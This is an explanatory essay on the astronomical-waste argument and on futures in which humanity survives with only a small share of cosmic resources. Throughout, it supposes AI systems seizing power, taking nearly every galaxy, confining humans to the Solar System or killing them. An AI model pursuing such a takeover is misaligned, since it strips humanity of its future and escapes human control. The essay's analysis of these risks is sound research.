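# How much value is lost if humanity survives but keeps only part of the future's resources

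## The astronomical-waste argument and the case where humans survive

The astronomical-waste argument concerns how much good the universe's resources could support and how much humanity would lose by never using them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named it in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). Stars burn whether or not anyone uses their energy. An advanced civilization could use that energy to support good lives, so some potential value is lost each year it goes unused, and enormously more would be lost if a catastrophe kept humanity from ever using it.

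Writers mostly cite the argument when they discuss human extinction. But humans could also survive, perhaps comfortably, while nearly all the stars go to someone else or to no one. Nesov's *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* describes one such future, in which AI systems care slightly about humanity and take almost everything, leaving it only enough to live well. Such a future could be nearly as bad as extinction or nearly as good as the best available future, depending on how value grows with resources and on what happens to the resources humanity doesn't get.

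Philosophers use the term *cosmic endowment* for all the matter and energy that a civilization starting from Earth could ever reach and use. It is finite because the expanding universe keeps carrying stars out of reach, so the entry *Cosmic endowment* on the discussion forum LessWrong includes only the stars that probes from Earth could get to in time.

### What a delay costs

Bostrom wanted a lower bound on the loss, so he looked only at the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. He noted that this is a small part of what a civilization could colonize. He set aside a higher estimate by Milan Ćirković, at least 10^46 lives lost per century of delay, because it assumed that a civilization could use all of the lost energy productively, and no known technology comes close to that.

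His own calculation needs three numbers. The supercluster contains roughly 10^13 stars, or ten trillion. With advanced nanotechnology, a civilization could build a planet-sized computer that draws on a star and performs about 10^42 operations per second. A human brain performs about 10^17 operations per second, or fewer. Multiplying the first two numbers and dividing by the third gives the number of human minds that the supercluster could run at once:

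10^13 × 10^42 ÷ 10^17 = 10^38

If a life lasts about a century, each century of delay means about 10^38 fewer lives, or about 10^29 fewer for each second of delay. He thought that simulating enough of the surroundings to give these minds ordinary human experiences would take little extra computation.

All this assumes that a mind running on a computer is a person whose life can go well. For readers who doubt this, Bostrom gives a second estimate that counts only biological humans. If about 10^10 people could live around an average star, the supercluster has room for 10^23 people at a time, and each second of delay loses more than ten trillion potential lives.

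The two estimates differ by fifteen orders of magnitude. This did not trouble Bostrom, because he only wanted to show that the numbers are huge. The exact total matters even less in the next step of the argument, because he compares two fractions of it and the total cancels out.

### Why safety comes before speed

Taken alone, these figures seem to favor speed, since colonizing the supercluster one second earlier would add some 10^29 lives. Bostrom responds that humanity could also fail to reach the stars at all. He calls a risk *existential* if it threatens to wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or to curtail its potential permanently and drastically. The paper doesn't specify how large a loss must be to count as drastic.

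Comparing a delay with a risk requires *expected value*, which is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. By this measure, a 1% chance of losing everything is as bad as a certain loss of 1% of everything.

Now suppose that galaxies stay usable for a billion years, and that a colonized supercluster would produce the same value in each of those years. A delay of one year forfeits a billionth of the total. One percentage point of existential risk forfeits a hundredth of it, in expectation. The two losses are equal when the delay reaches ten million years:

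0.01 × 1,000,000,000 years = 10,000,000 years

Bostrom does not write this out, but he says that reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years. His reason is that galaxies last for billions of years, whereas the delays that anyone could realistically cause last for years or decades. The figure is a minimum for another reason, which he does not mention, because a delay loses value only if humanity survives to go through it. If the chance of survival is one half, the same reduction is worth a delay of nearly 20 million years.

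The Effective Altruism Forum's encyclopedia entry *Astronomical waste* describes how Paul Christiano reached a similar conclusion by a different route. The cosmos is about 10 billion years old, so one should not expect it to lose more than about one part in 10 billion of its usable value per year. A decade of delay therefore loses perhaps a billionth of the total. A 0.1% risk of existential catastrophe over the same decade means an expected loss of a thousandth, which is a million times as much. At Christiano's rate, a full percentage point of risk would equal the loss from 100 million years of delay. That is ten times the figure above, but the difference doesn't matter because both are far longer than any delay people could cause.

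Both calculations also assume that the resources run out because the stars burn down, which is outside human control. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress*, the philosopher Toby Ord shows that the value of faster progress depends on this assumption. If an outside event ends humanity's future, then reaching every stage of development a year sooner adds an extra year at the end, when life may be at its best. If humanity's own progress brings about the end, such as through some final invention, then the end also comes a year sooner, and humanity has only skipped a year. A delay would then lose nothing, and the argument for speed would be weaker still.

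So Bostrom argues that a standard utilitarian, who wants the greatest possible total well-being, should make reducing existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four". More than twenty years later, in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) repeats that very long delays can be best from this impersonal standpoint if they lower existential risk. But that paper is about the interests of people already alive, and for them he often favours moving fast.

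### What the argument assumes

Bostrom assumes that the future lives would be worth living. He considers this a modest assumption, because most people think present lives are worth living, and a civilization able to settle the supercluster could presumably provide at least minimally good conditions. The argument does not need a utilitarian account of what makes a life good. The conclusion is the same if pleasure is replaced by flourishing, relationships, noble character or the appreciation of beauty.

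The argument depends more on two other conditions. The first is that value adds up across people, so one person's welfare does not count for less because many others are also happy. The second is that a good does not count for less because it comes later.

He relaxes both assumptions. He allows that part of what is good may not add up in this way. For example, a growing population may produce less and less new diversity per head. He says the conclusion still holds as long as some significant component of the good adds up well enough. He also says the argument holds with "some degree" of discounting for time, but he doesn't give a figure.

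Under a constant discount rate of 3% a year, the medium case in Bostrom's 2026 paper, an endless stream of value is worth about 33 years of that stream. Reducing existential risk by one percentage point then justifies a delay of about four months, so speed becomes a serious consideration alongside safety. At 0.001% a year, the same reduction justifies a delay of about a thousand years, and safety matters far more than speed. Bostrom's conclusion therefore holds at very low discount rates but not at the higher rates that people sometimes apply to their own lives.

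In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord argues for a discount rate of zero for well-being. He notes that economists have good reason to discount money, because later recipients will probably be richer and get less out of each dollar, but that this is no reason to discount well-being itself. People may be impatient about their own pleasures, but in experiments they are roughly indifferent to when someone else receives a benefit, and there are strong moral grounds for treating people equally whenever they live. The chance that humanity will no longer exist at some later date is a real reason to give that date less weight. Ord accounts for this chance through probabilities, as does the calculation above.

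### From extinction to a small share

Bostrom counted the stars put to good use, regardless of whether any humans are alive. If humanity survives around one star while the other ten trillion benefit nobody, the waste is almost as great as if humanity had died out.

*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), an article from the research organisation Forethought, gives an example in which AI causes an existential catastrophe without human extinction. A superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human, has goals at odds with ours. It takes power and creates a future of almost no value, but conserves *Homo sapiens* much as humans have conserved giant pandas.

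Bostrom coined "astronomical waste" for the value lost by delaying expansion into space. The encyclopedia entry *Astronomical waste* notes that later writers typically use the term for the value lost when expansion fails or is flawed. A future in which humanity keeps only a tiny fraction of the available resources is a case of flawed expansion.

Let the *share*, s, be the fraction of the cosmic endowment that humanity and its chosen successors control in the long run. The *remainder*, 1 − s, either goes unused or belongs to others, such as AI systems or civilizations from elsewhere. Ord plots the value of humanity's future at each moment as a curve over time, so the area under the curve is the total value. On such a graph, a delay removes a thin slice of the area, extinction removes everything after a certain date, and a permanent loss of share lowers the curve from the date of the loss onwards.

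Applying the same ratio to Bostrom's figures gives the size of that loss, though he did not do this calculation himself. It keeps the billion usable years and assumes, for now, that value is proportional to resources and that the resources given up produce nothing of value. Permanently giving up 1% of the endowment then removes 1% of the value of every future year, and so loses as much as a delay of 10 million years. Keeping *only* 1% loses as much as a delay of 990 million years.

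| Event | Part of the total value lost | Equivalent delay |
|---|---|---|
| Colonization starts a century late | 0.00001% | 100 years |
| Extinction risk rises by one percentage point | 1% (in expectation) | 10 million years |
| Humanity permanently gives up 1% of the endowment | 1% | 10 million years |
| Humanity permanently keeps only 1% of the endowment | 99% | 990 million years |
| Humanity dies out and the resources go unused | 100% | 1 billion years |

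If galaxies last longer than a billion years, the delays in every row but the first grow in proportion, while the factor of 99 stays the same. Discounting for time does not change that factor either, because losing a share of the resources removes the same fraction of value from every year. In the argument about delay, by contrast, a modest discount rate was enough to overturn the result.

Nesov compares the loss from delay with the loss from a smaller share. Humanity could build AI soon and receive a sliver of the future's resources within ten years, or it could wait, perhaps for as little as a thousand years, and keep much more. By the ratio above, waiting a thousand years loses one millionth of the total, while keeping only 1% instead of everything loses 990,000 times as much. The comparison assumes that humanity would survive the wait and that waiting would secure the larger share, and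 both assumptions are easier to dispute than the arithmetic.

On the assumptions behind the table, extinction is barely worse than survival with 1% of the supercluster. This is odd, because that 1% still contains a hundred billion stars, with room for 10^21 biological people on Bostrom's estimate, so a humanity that kept it could be far better off than humanity is today. The loss is so large only because it is measured against everything humanity could have had.

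The argument for the case where humans survive also depends more on the assumptions than Bostrom's own argument does. If humanity goes extinct and nobody else is around, these resources produce no value, however value depends on their amount. If humanity keeps 1% of them, some value remains, and how much depends entirely on that relation. Suppose that half of what matters is like Bostrom's diversity and can be fully achieved with 1% of the resources, while the other half grows in proportion to them. Keeping 1% then loses a little under half of the total value instead of 99%. That is still a vast loss, so his point about a "significant component" holds, but extinction is about twice as bad as keeping the small share. The loss is also smaller, for a separate reason, if others put the remaining resources to good use.

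The philosopher Nick Beckstead made the general version of this step in *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument* (2013), which lays out Bostrom's reasoning in numbered premises. On this reasoning, humanity's future influence is astronomically large in expectation, so the expected value of the future is too. What matters most, then, is to maximize humanity's long-term potential. Some actions reduce existential risk by more than a ridiculously small amount, so we should decide what to do mainly by the effect on existential risk. Beckstead objects to the last inference because many other lasting changes also affect humanity's potential, and the premises don't single out existential risk. He would broaden the conclusion to cover any lasting change in the world's trajectory. A permanent change in humanity's share is one such change, and, as Beckstead adds elsewhere, so is a lasting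 change in the quality of life.

Bostrom replied by e-mail, and Beckstead printed the reply under his essay. Bostrom wrote that getting permanently stuck in a radically suboptimal state already counts as an existential risk, and that the concept works well if likely futures are either very good or very bad. If they are spread evenly between the extremes, he wrote, one would need "a more complicated calculation". Humanity's share of the endowment could be a millionth, a tenth, most of it, or anything in between, so a rule that sorts futures into catastrophes and the rest will treat some very different outcomes alike.

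### What the comparison needs

There are three outcomes to compare. In *extinction*, all humans die and leave no successors whom humans would accept as their own, so s is 0. The value of the future can still depend on what killed them, so one always has to specify the cause. If an asteroid kills everyone, the stars may go unused, whereas AI systems that killed everyone might go on to use them. In *survival with a small share*, people live on but s is small. If they can never regain more, this is *permanent disempowerment*. In *control of most resources*, s is close to 1, but humanity may or may not use those resources well.

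Comparing the three in expected value requires:

- the size of the cosmic endowment, and the share that humanity keeps in each outcome
- the probability of each outcome
- the way value depends on the share, and in particular whether twice the resources produce twice the value
- how well humanity would use what it keeps
- the value of the remainder in other hands, per unit of resources, on a scale where the best human-directed use is 1, no use is 0 and harmful use is negative

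## Which futures count as a catastrophe

Suppose AI systems take every galaxy within reach and leave humanity only the Solar System. People there live comfortably but can never expand beyond it. Some writers would say that humanity has survived, and others would call this an existential catastrophe. They may agree on every fact and differ only in their definitions.

The Solar System case is a good test of the definitions. To keep it simple, we first assume that "humanity" means humans and the successors they choose, that value is proportional to resources, and that the AIs produce nothing of value with the remaining resources.

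### The definitions and the Solar System case

Bostrom's definition of existential risk, as a threat of extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of potential, goes back to his *Existential Risks* (2002). There he sorted the bad outcomes into four groups:

- In a *bang*, intelligent life dies out in a fairly sudden disaster.
- In a *crunch*, humans live on but never develop into "posthumanity", a far more capable form of life.
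- In a *shriek*, they do develop, but attain only an extremely narrow band of what is possible and desirable.
- In a *whimper*, a posthuman civilization arises and then gradually loses all, or nearly all, of what we value.

The Solar System case is an existential catastrophe on this definition. It is a shriek if the AIs let people improve themselves as they wish around their one star, and a crunch if the AIs keep people as they are today. Bostrom lists faulty superintelligence as both a bang, because it might kill everyone, and a shriek, because it might take over and pursue the wrong goals.

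*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom 2013) gives the later and more widely used version. It classifies catastrophes by how they affect *technological maturity*, meaning close to the greatest economic productivity and control over nature that is feasible. Humanity can die out before reaching maturity (*human extinction*) or survive without ever reaching it (*permanent stagnation*). It can also reach maturity in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed" (*flawed realization*), or reach it with good prospects and later lose them (*subsequent ruination*). "Dismally" means that humanity can realize only a small part of the value it could otherwise have had, and "irremediably" means that nobody can feasibly fix this later.

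The future of the people in the Solar System is a flawed realization if they have mature technology, and permanent stagnation if the AIs withhold it. How much humanity holds at a given moment doesn't determine whether its future is a catastrophe, because even a civilization with a splendid future begins with one planet and perhaps part of its solar system. Bostrom estimates that such a civilization would need billions of years to reach even 1% of the resources it could ever attain. Early on, it would look much like the Solar System case, except that it could keep growing.

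Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, distinguishes extinction, unrecoverable collapse and unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilization survives in a terrible form with little or no value. The Solar System case fits none of these well, since life there is pleasant, but it fits his general definition of existential catastrophe, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Ord leaves the threshold vague but requires that "very little remains" (quoted in a post for the research group Convergence Analysis). He adds that merely locking in the present state would count, if humanity's potential greatly exceeds it. He compares this to parents choosing not to educate their child, who doesn't suffer at the time, although the long-term result may be catastrophic.

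These definitions have trouble with losses that might not be permanent. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, imagine a totalitarian regime that takes over the Earth and leaves humanity only a slight chance of escaping. We have the same reasons to prevent this as to prevent any existential catastrophe, but if humanity does escape, its potential was never permanently destroyed. They therefore define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of *expected* value.

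Suppose that full control of the endowment is worth 1, that the Solar System alone is worth practically 0, and that humanity has a 50% chance of full control. The expected value is 0.5. The AIs then confine humanity to the Solar System, leaving a 2% chance of regaining control. The expected value falls to 0.02, a loss of 96%, so this is an existential catastrophe even though humanity might still recover. If the 2% chance later disappears, humanity loses nearly all its remaining expected value. That is a second existential catastrophe, though the absolute loss is only one twenty-fourth as large as the first. If humanity instead regains control, Cotton-Barratt and Ord would call this an *existential eucatastrophe*, an event that greatly raises expected value.

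In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) concludes that "potential", properly understood, amounts to expected value. She rejects defining it as the value of the best future that is still possible. A dictatorship with a 1% chance of being overthrown seems to be an existential catastrophe, even though the best possible future remains as good as before. The same is true of AIs that confine humanity but have a 1% chance of one day releasing it.

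### "Doom" and existential catastrophe

People who forecast the effects of AI often state a "P(doom)", an informal probability that AI leads to some terrible outcome. Nesov argued in 2025 that these figures are ambiguous because they don't show whether the speaker counts futures like the Solar System case as doom.

Someone who puts P(doom) at 20%, meaning extinction or something comparably horrible, may also give a probability of 70–78% to futures in which humans survive with a tiny share of the future's resources. Those futures are existential catastrophes in Bostrom's sense, so this person's total probability of existential catastrophe is 90–98%. That leaves only 2–10% for futures in which humanity keeps most of its potential, far less than the 80% a listener might infer from "20% doom".

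Nesov compares this to a *motte and bailey*, in which someone defends a modest claim when challenged but otherwise talks as if a bolder one were true. Here the modest claim is that doom is unlikely, and the bolder one is that existential catastrophe is unlikely. A pessimist can do the opposite by giving a very high P(doom) that includes mild losses of control, while putting extinction at only 50%. Nesov therefore recommends dropping the word "doom" and saying how much of the probability is for permanent disempowerment.

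According to *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp 2024), the media have repeatedly reported Ord's one-in-six estimate for existential catastrophe as the probability of human extinction. Cotton-Barratt and Ord advise people to say "extinction risk" when they mean the risk of extinction.

Several people have objected to Nesov's usage. One objection is that most people judge a future by comparing it with the present. Humanity doesn't own any other galaxies now, so failing to acquire them is a disappointment, whereas "doom" suggests life gets much worse. Cremer and Kemp make a related complaint about Bostrom's definition, which puts a billion years of sustainable and equitable life without major technological progress in the same class as near-term extinction in a nuclear war. They doubt that many people would see the two as morally equivalent.

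Nesov answers that humanity is the only intelligent species known to be in a position to claim these resources. Until someone builds AI that can take them away, humanity can count on a large part of them. But this assumes that humanity would expand, which is uncertain even without AI. Debris in orbit could block access to space, or people could decide that distant galaxies aren't worth reaching. It would be strange to call a flourishing civilization doomed because it prefers to stay at home. The definitions can avoid this, since people who stay by choice keep their potential as long as they can still choose to leave, which they can't in the Solar System case.

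Another objection concerns the word "existential". When people call a war existential for a country, they mean the country could cease to exist, not that it could miss out on growth. Greaves has some sympathy for this, but points out that a different name would still need a definition. She also suggests that the term does concern existence, because it refers to whether a flourishing future will exist. Nesov wants to keep the term as Bostrom defined it because it reminds people that the far future is at stake in decisions they make now.

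The objection about the present and the objection about the word both concern what people call a catastrophe. If they succeed, the Solar System case needs another name, but humanity still loses the same number of galaxies. Whether that loss matters to people who have never had the galaxies is an ethical question that a definition can't settle.

### How large a loss must be

A future with 1% of humanity's potential could still be wonderful. One commenter on Nesov's post grants that such a future should probably count as an existential catastrophe under the definition, but usually reserves the term for losses above 99.999%, to avoid applying it to extremely good futures merely because they fall far short of the best.

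In the forum discussion *How likely do you think it is that the overall value*, one participant treats even a 10% loss as existential, and another replies that some people would regard keeping 90% as a victory. Greaves suggests a 90% loss as the threshold but says that 50% would also be reasonable.

Nesov puts the number of reachable galaxies at about four billion. If all galaxies are equally valuable, each threshold implies a number that humanity must keep to avoid an existential catastrophe:

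| Smallest loss that counts | Galaxies humanity must keep |
|---|---|
| 10% | 3.6 billion |
| 50% | 2 billion |
| 90% | 400 million |
| 99.999% | 40,000 |

The Solar System is a tiny part of one galaxy, so on these assumptions it falls below every threshold in the table. The choice of threshold matters for intermediate shares. A humanity with a hundred million galaxies has suffered an existential catastrophe by the 90% standard but not by the 99.999% standard, under which it has 2,500 times the minimum needed to avoid one.

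Greaves applies her percentages to expected value, so the result also depends on what humanity could expect beforehand. On her definition, an event is an existential catastrophe if

E(now) − E(event) > α × [E(now) − E(extinction)]

Here E(now) is the expected value of the future as things stand, E(event) is its expected value if the event happens, and E(extinction) is its expected value if humanity painlessly dies out at once. The fraction α sets the threshold. Suppose again that E(now) is 0.5 and E(extinction) is 0. With α at 90%, the loss must exceed 0.45, so the Solar System case is an existential catastrophe if that whole future is worth less than 0.05. With α at 50%, the cutoff rises to 0.25.

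The commenter who uses the 99.999% threshold also suggested an absolute standard, under which a future would count as extremely poor if its total value were at most a thousand times that of the happiest billion human lives in 2024. That limit equals the value of 10^12 very happy lives. Bostrom calculates that a billion people living on Earth for a billion years would amount to 10^16 lives of normal length. If those lives were equally happy, Earth alone would provide ten thousand times the limit. By this standard, the Solar System case is not a catastrophe, even though humanity has lost practically everything it could have had.

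Cremer and Kemp object that the standard definitions are unfit for rigorous risk assessment because they don't specify how severe the loss must be or how likely it must be to last. The objection is fair, but choosing a percentage would make the boundary precise without making it less arbitrary. The forum participant who questioned the 10% threshold also proposed asking what fraction of the future's value to expect. We need that figure anyway to compare options by expected value, and we can do so without a boundary. A boundary matters more for rules like Bostrom's maxipok, which rank actions only by their probability of avoiding existential catastrophe.

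### Whether the AIs count as humanity

So far "humanity" has meant humans and their chosen successors. Bostrom uses the word for all Earth-originating intelligent life, by which he means life capable of developing language, science, technology and cumulative culture. AIs that run billions of galaxies would presumably qualify. He chose the broad definition because he saw no reason to think that what we value depends on belonging to a biological species, and because our descendants might change themselves greatly for the better.

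On this reading, Earth-originating intelligent life owns everything in the case where humans keep only the Solar System. Whether its potential is lost depends on what the AIs do with their galaxies. If the AIs are not conscious, the future may be rich but have nobody to enjoy the wealth, which Bostrom gives as an example of flawed realization. If they are conscious and flourish, there may be no existential catastrophe, even though humans are confined to one star system.

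On the same reading, the death of all humans might not be an existential catastrophe. If flourishing AIs killed every human, Earth-originating intelligent life would survive, and its potential might be largely intact. But it could be an existential catastrophe if AIs wasted the resources outside the Solar System, even if humans lived comfortably within it.

Greaves partly agrees. She writes that, from an impartial point of view, replacement by AI need not be a catastrophe if the AIs are intelligent and sentient, or if they create many other beings whose lives go well. Ord's definition is also broad. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) notes that he wants "humanity" to include any new kinds of moral agents that we give rise to. The report still treats the permanent and unintentional disempowerment of nearly all humans as an existential catastrophe, though it grants that one can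 question this. The word "unintentional" matters because humans might willingly hand the galaxies to AIs they regard as their heirs, and those galaxies would then count as part of humanity's share.

### Stating an outcome without ambiguity

Cremer and Kemp propose studying how likely humans are to die out separately from the ethics of which futures are good. Similarly, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) divides the possible results of an AI disaster into recoverable disruption, irreversible collapse of civilization, permanent disempowerment and extinction. It defines extinction as the disappearance of all living humans, so the AIs' status doesn't affect whether an outcome counts as extinction. But one category, such as permanent disempowerment, can include both people in cages and people who govern a million galaxies.

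Anyone who states a probability can avoid these ambiguities by answering five questions about the outcome:

1. **Who is alive?** Say whether the people now living survive, whether they have descendants, and whether any successors are ones that humans would accept as their own.
2. **What share do they hold?** Give s as a number or a range, since "a small share" could mean one star or a tenth of all galaxies.
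3. **Can the share grow?** Say whether humans could ever gain more, and how likely that is.
4. **How freely do they live?** Say whether they govern themselves and may improve their own minds and bodies. Survival under cruel conditions can be worse than extinction.
5. **Who holds the rest?** Say whether it goes unused or who controls it, and what they do with it.

In the Solar System case, humans and their descendants survive and live comfortably, but they hold only one star out of about four billion galaxies and can never gain more. AIs that humans did not choose as successors hold everything else. The case does not specify whether the humans govern themselves or what the AIs do with their share. Two people can therefore assign the same probability to "humans keep the Solar System" while imagining very different futures.

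## How large the total is and what a given share amounts to

The share s is a fraction, so the amount humanity has if it keeps 1% depends on the size of the whole. Some sources put the number of reachable stars at about 4 × 10^20 and others at about 10^22, which is 25 times as many.

### What limits the endowment

The accelerating expansion of space limits which galaxies a civilization could ever reach. In a universe of fixed size, a ship could get to any galaxy, even with the speed of light as a limit, if it travelled long enough. The expansion is accelerating because of *dark energy*, an unknown form of energy that fills all of space. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, Ord (2021) works out what this means for a civilization that wants to spread. He uses the standard cosmological model, in which the distances between groups of galaxies will eventually double every 12 billion years.

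Light that leaves Earth today will never reach a galaxy that is now more than 16.5 billion light years away, because such galaxies are receding faster and faster. Ord calls the region inside this distance the *affectable universe*. It contains less than 5% of the galaxies in the observable universe, which extends 46.4 billion light years in every direction.

The Milky Way belongs to the Local Group, a collection of 55 galaxies that gravity will hold together as the universe expands. In about 150 billion years, even light will be unable to cross from the Local Group to its nearest neighbours, so a civilization that hasn't left by then will be limited to those 55 galaxies.

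Matter is the other limit. About 98% of the matter in the affectable universe is either dark matter, which nobody knows how to use, or gas so thinly spread between galaxies that collecting it may be impossible. Stars are a small part of the rest, and they will give off less than 0.1% of their mass as light. A civilization could get much more energy from the same matter by dropping it into black holes, which turns 5.7% of its mass into light. So the number of stars is a convenient measure of the endowment, but it doesn't limit what technology could do with it. A civilization can't escape the limits by moving its minds onto computers, because the accessible universe can store only a finite amount of information, as *The upper limit of value* points out.

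All this assumes that the density of dark energy stays constant. If it falls fast enough as space expands, the expansion will stop accelerating and no galaxy will be permanently out of reach. Ord suspects that usable resources would still be finite, because most matter may decay before anyone reaches the farthest galaxies, and because other civilizations would claim some of them. If the density rises instead, the expansion will eventually tear apart galaxies, planets and atoms. When Ord wrote, measurements fitted a constant density but did not rule out the alternatives.

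### Why the estimates differ

Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, asked how hard it would be for humanity to send self-copying probes to every galaxy within reach. In their design, machines take Mercury apart and turn it into a swarm of solar collectors, which power the probe launchers. Each probe carries a 30-gram device that can build more devices out of an asteroid. Even the version of this plan that uses the most energy needs only about six hours of the Sun's output.

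To count the targets, they calculated how far an unpowered probe gets as space expands, and multiplied the volume of that sphere by the average density of bright galaxies:

| Launch speed (fraction of light speed) | Greatest distance reached | Galaxies within reach |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 13.3 billion light years | 4.13 billion |
| 80% | 7.6 billion light years | 762 million |
| 50% | 4.0 billion light years | 116 million |

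Ord estimates that the affectable universe contains 17.5 billion galaxies, which he rounds up to 20 billion because the count is uncertain. His unrounded figure is a little over four times the top figure in the table, for two reasons. He measures how far light can travel, which is farther than a coasting probe can get because the probe gradually loses speed relative to the galaxies around it. His sphere therefore has 1.9 times the volume. He also uses a newer estimate of galaxy density, which is about 2.2 times the density of bright galaxies that Armstrong and Sandberg used.

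Ships can avoid some of the loss from coasting if they stop on the way and accelerate again. A ship that maintains half of light speed gets half as far as light does, or 8.25 billion light years, which is twice the distance in the bottom row of the table. Since volume grows with the cube of distance, the ship can reach eight times as much space.

The number of stars per galaxy accounts for the rest of the disagreement. *Cosmic endowment* gives a figure of 4 × 10^20 stars, which equals four billion galaxies with 10^11 stars each. Ord gives a range of 10^21 to 10^23 stars. The middle of that range on a logarithmic scale is 10^22, or 20 billion galaxies with 5 × 10^11 stars each. The higher estimate therefore has five times as many galaxies and five times as many stars in each, which gives the factor of 25.

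Twenty billion galaxies is the better figure for the endowment because by definition it includes everything a civilization from Earth could ever reach, whereas Armstrong and Sandberg's four billion depends on one way of launching probes. For stars we can use 10^22, though this may be too high. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that the visible universe contains 5 × 10^22 stars, and the affectable universe has about 4.5% of the visible universe's volume, which suggests roughly 2 × 10^21 stars. An error of this size changes the share that one star represents but hardly affects comparisons between shares of 1% and 50%.

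For the thresholds of existential catastrophe, we used Nesov's figure of four billion galaxies, which is close to Armstrong and Sandberg's. If the total is 20 billion instead, humanity must keep five times as many galaxies to stay above each threshold. The Solar System is far below every threshold with either total.

### What each share could support

Bostrom's supercluster had ten trillion stars, a billionth of the 10^22 used here, but his figures per star still apply. He allowed ten billion biological people per star, or enough computing power for 10^25 human minds. The table applies these figures to five holdings. For Earth, the computing figure assumes computers powered by the sunlight that reaches the planet, about one two-billionth of the Sun's output.

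| Holding | Share s | Biological people at one time | Digital minds at one time | How long the stars could support them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 5 × 10^-32 | 10^10 | 5 × 10^15 | about 1 billion years |
| One star system | 10^-22 | 10^10 | 10^25 | about 5 billion years around the Sun |
| One average galaxy | 5 × 10^-11 | 5 × 10^21 | 5 × 10^36 | trillions of years |
| 1% of the endowment | 0.01 | 10^30 | 10^45 | trillions of years |
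| Half of the endowment | 0.5 | 5 × 10^31 | 5 × 10^46 | trillions of years |

The billion years for Earth is an estimate of how long the planet will stay habitable for humans, cited in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021). If humanity lasted only as long as a typical mammal species, it would have a little over 200,000 years left. The table shows the same number of biological people for Earth and for a whole star system only because Bostrom assumed a population per star not much larger than Earth's today. Habitats built throughout the Solar System could support far more people.

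A larger share always has room for more people. Half the endowment has room for ten billion times as many as one galaxy. But shares larger than one galaxy don't provide starlight for much longer, because any large galaxy has small stars that burn for trillions of years and will keep forming new ones for at least a trillion years.

After that, a civilization has to live on what it has stored. Twice the store supports the same population for twice as long. On this simple reckoning, ten billion people with an average galaxy could survive 500 billion times as long as ten billion people with one star, if their machines and the matter itself last that long. They still could not survive forever. Krauss and Starkman (2000) argue in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* that eternal life made of matter is implausible in any universe.

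A civilization that waits may also get more computation out of each unit of energy. Erasing a bit of information takes less energy at lower temperatures, and the radiation that fills space is cooling as the universe expands. Ord calculates that in 500 billion years it could be a trillion times colder, so the same energy would power a trillion times as much computation. He treats this as an upper bound, because reliable hardware may be impossible at such temperatures, and he notes that other researchers have questioned the method. People confined to the Solar System could benefit only if they kept some of the Sun's matter from burning, because the Sun will burn out long before then.

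A small share also limits how large a single mind can be. On Bostrom's figures, no mind around one star can do more computing per second than 10^25 human brains. More stars raise the limit, but only up to a point, because the parts of a mind can stay in contact indefinitely only if gravity holds them together. The Virgo cluster, a nearby group of galaxies held together by gravity, contains around 1,000 galaxies, or about 5 × 10^-8 of the endowment. A civilization might build something larger by bringing in matter from elsewhere, but it could use at most about 2 billion galaxies, a tenth of the endowment, because a ship that went any farther could never come back. Someone who owned half the endowment could therefore have more minds than someone who owned a tenth, but could not have a larger mind that lasts.

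### What a year of delay costs

The affectable universe shrinks as space expands. Each year its radius, measured on today's scale, falls by about one light year, and about three galaxies become unreachable. Ord puts the annual loss at one part in 5 billion of the total.

Ord's figure is about twice Christiano's bound of one part in 10 billion, but Ord calculates his from the measured expansion of the universe. Both are well below the one part in a billion that we assumed for Bostrom's argument.

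Since delay costs galaxies, we can express it in the same unit as a reduced share. The delays in this table replace the earlier ones:

| Part of the endowment permanently lost | Delay that loses as much |
|---|---|
| One galaxy | 4 months |
| 1% | 50 million years |
| 20% | 1 billion years |
| 80% | 10 billion years |
| 99% | about 26 billion years |
| All but the Local Group | 150 billion years |

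Ord does not give the delay for 99%, but it can be calculated from his equations. The longer delays are not simple multiples of the shorter ones, because the number of galaxies lost each year falls as fewer remain.

Nesov's thousand-year wait for safer AI would therefore reduce the future's resources by one part in 5 million, a fifth of the earlier estimate. Ord notes that a year's delay makes up for the loss if it raises humanity's chance of success, or the quality of what humanity does in each galaxy, by one part in 5 billion.

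These figures leave out the starlight that goes unused during the delay. Ord thinks this may be insignificant, because a civilization that can use even a modest part of the mass of ordinary matter has far more energy available than the stars will ever radiate. If starlight is the only practical source, delay wastes more than the table shows. Travel time matters less than one might expect, because many stars will still be burning on arrival. At light speed, half of the reachable galaxies are within 30 billion years' travel and 99% are within 100 billion.

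### What humanity would otherwise have used

So far we have measured the loss against the whole endowment. But if AI systems take galaxies that humanity would never have used, those galaxies are hard to count as humanity's loss. A more careful comparison uses a *baseline*, b, the fraction of the endowment that humanity would have used if it had kept control. The absolute loss is then b − s, and the fraction lost is 1 − s/b.

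Suppose humanity ends up with 1% of whatever it would otherwise have used:

| Baseline | Galaxies humanity would have used | Galaxies it keeps | Galaxies it loses | Fraction lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole endowment | 20 billion | 200 million | 19.8 billion | 99% |
| Other civilizations hold half | 10 billion | 100 million | 9.9 billion | 99% |
| A 10% chance of settling everything, otherwise nothing (expected numbers) | 2 billion | 20 million | 1.98 billion | 99% |
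| Ships never exceed a tenth of light speed | 20 million | 200,000 | 19.8 million | 99% |

The absolute loss falls by a factor of a thousand from the first row to the last, but the fraction lost stays the same because humanity's holding shrinks in proportion to the baseline. If AI systems instead leave humanity a fixed number of galaxies, the fraction lost falls as the baseline shrinks. With ten million galaxies, humanity loses 99.95% in the first row and half in the last.

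Humanity might never have left the Solar System anyway, in which case no value would be lost by being confined to it. Armstrong and Sandberg's design makes this less likely than it may seem. If a launch takes hours of one star's energy output, a small group within a rich civilization could supply the energy, so settlement would fail to happen only if nearly everyone declined or someone forbade it.

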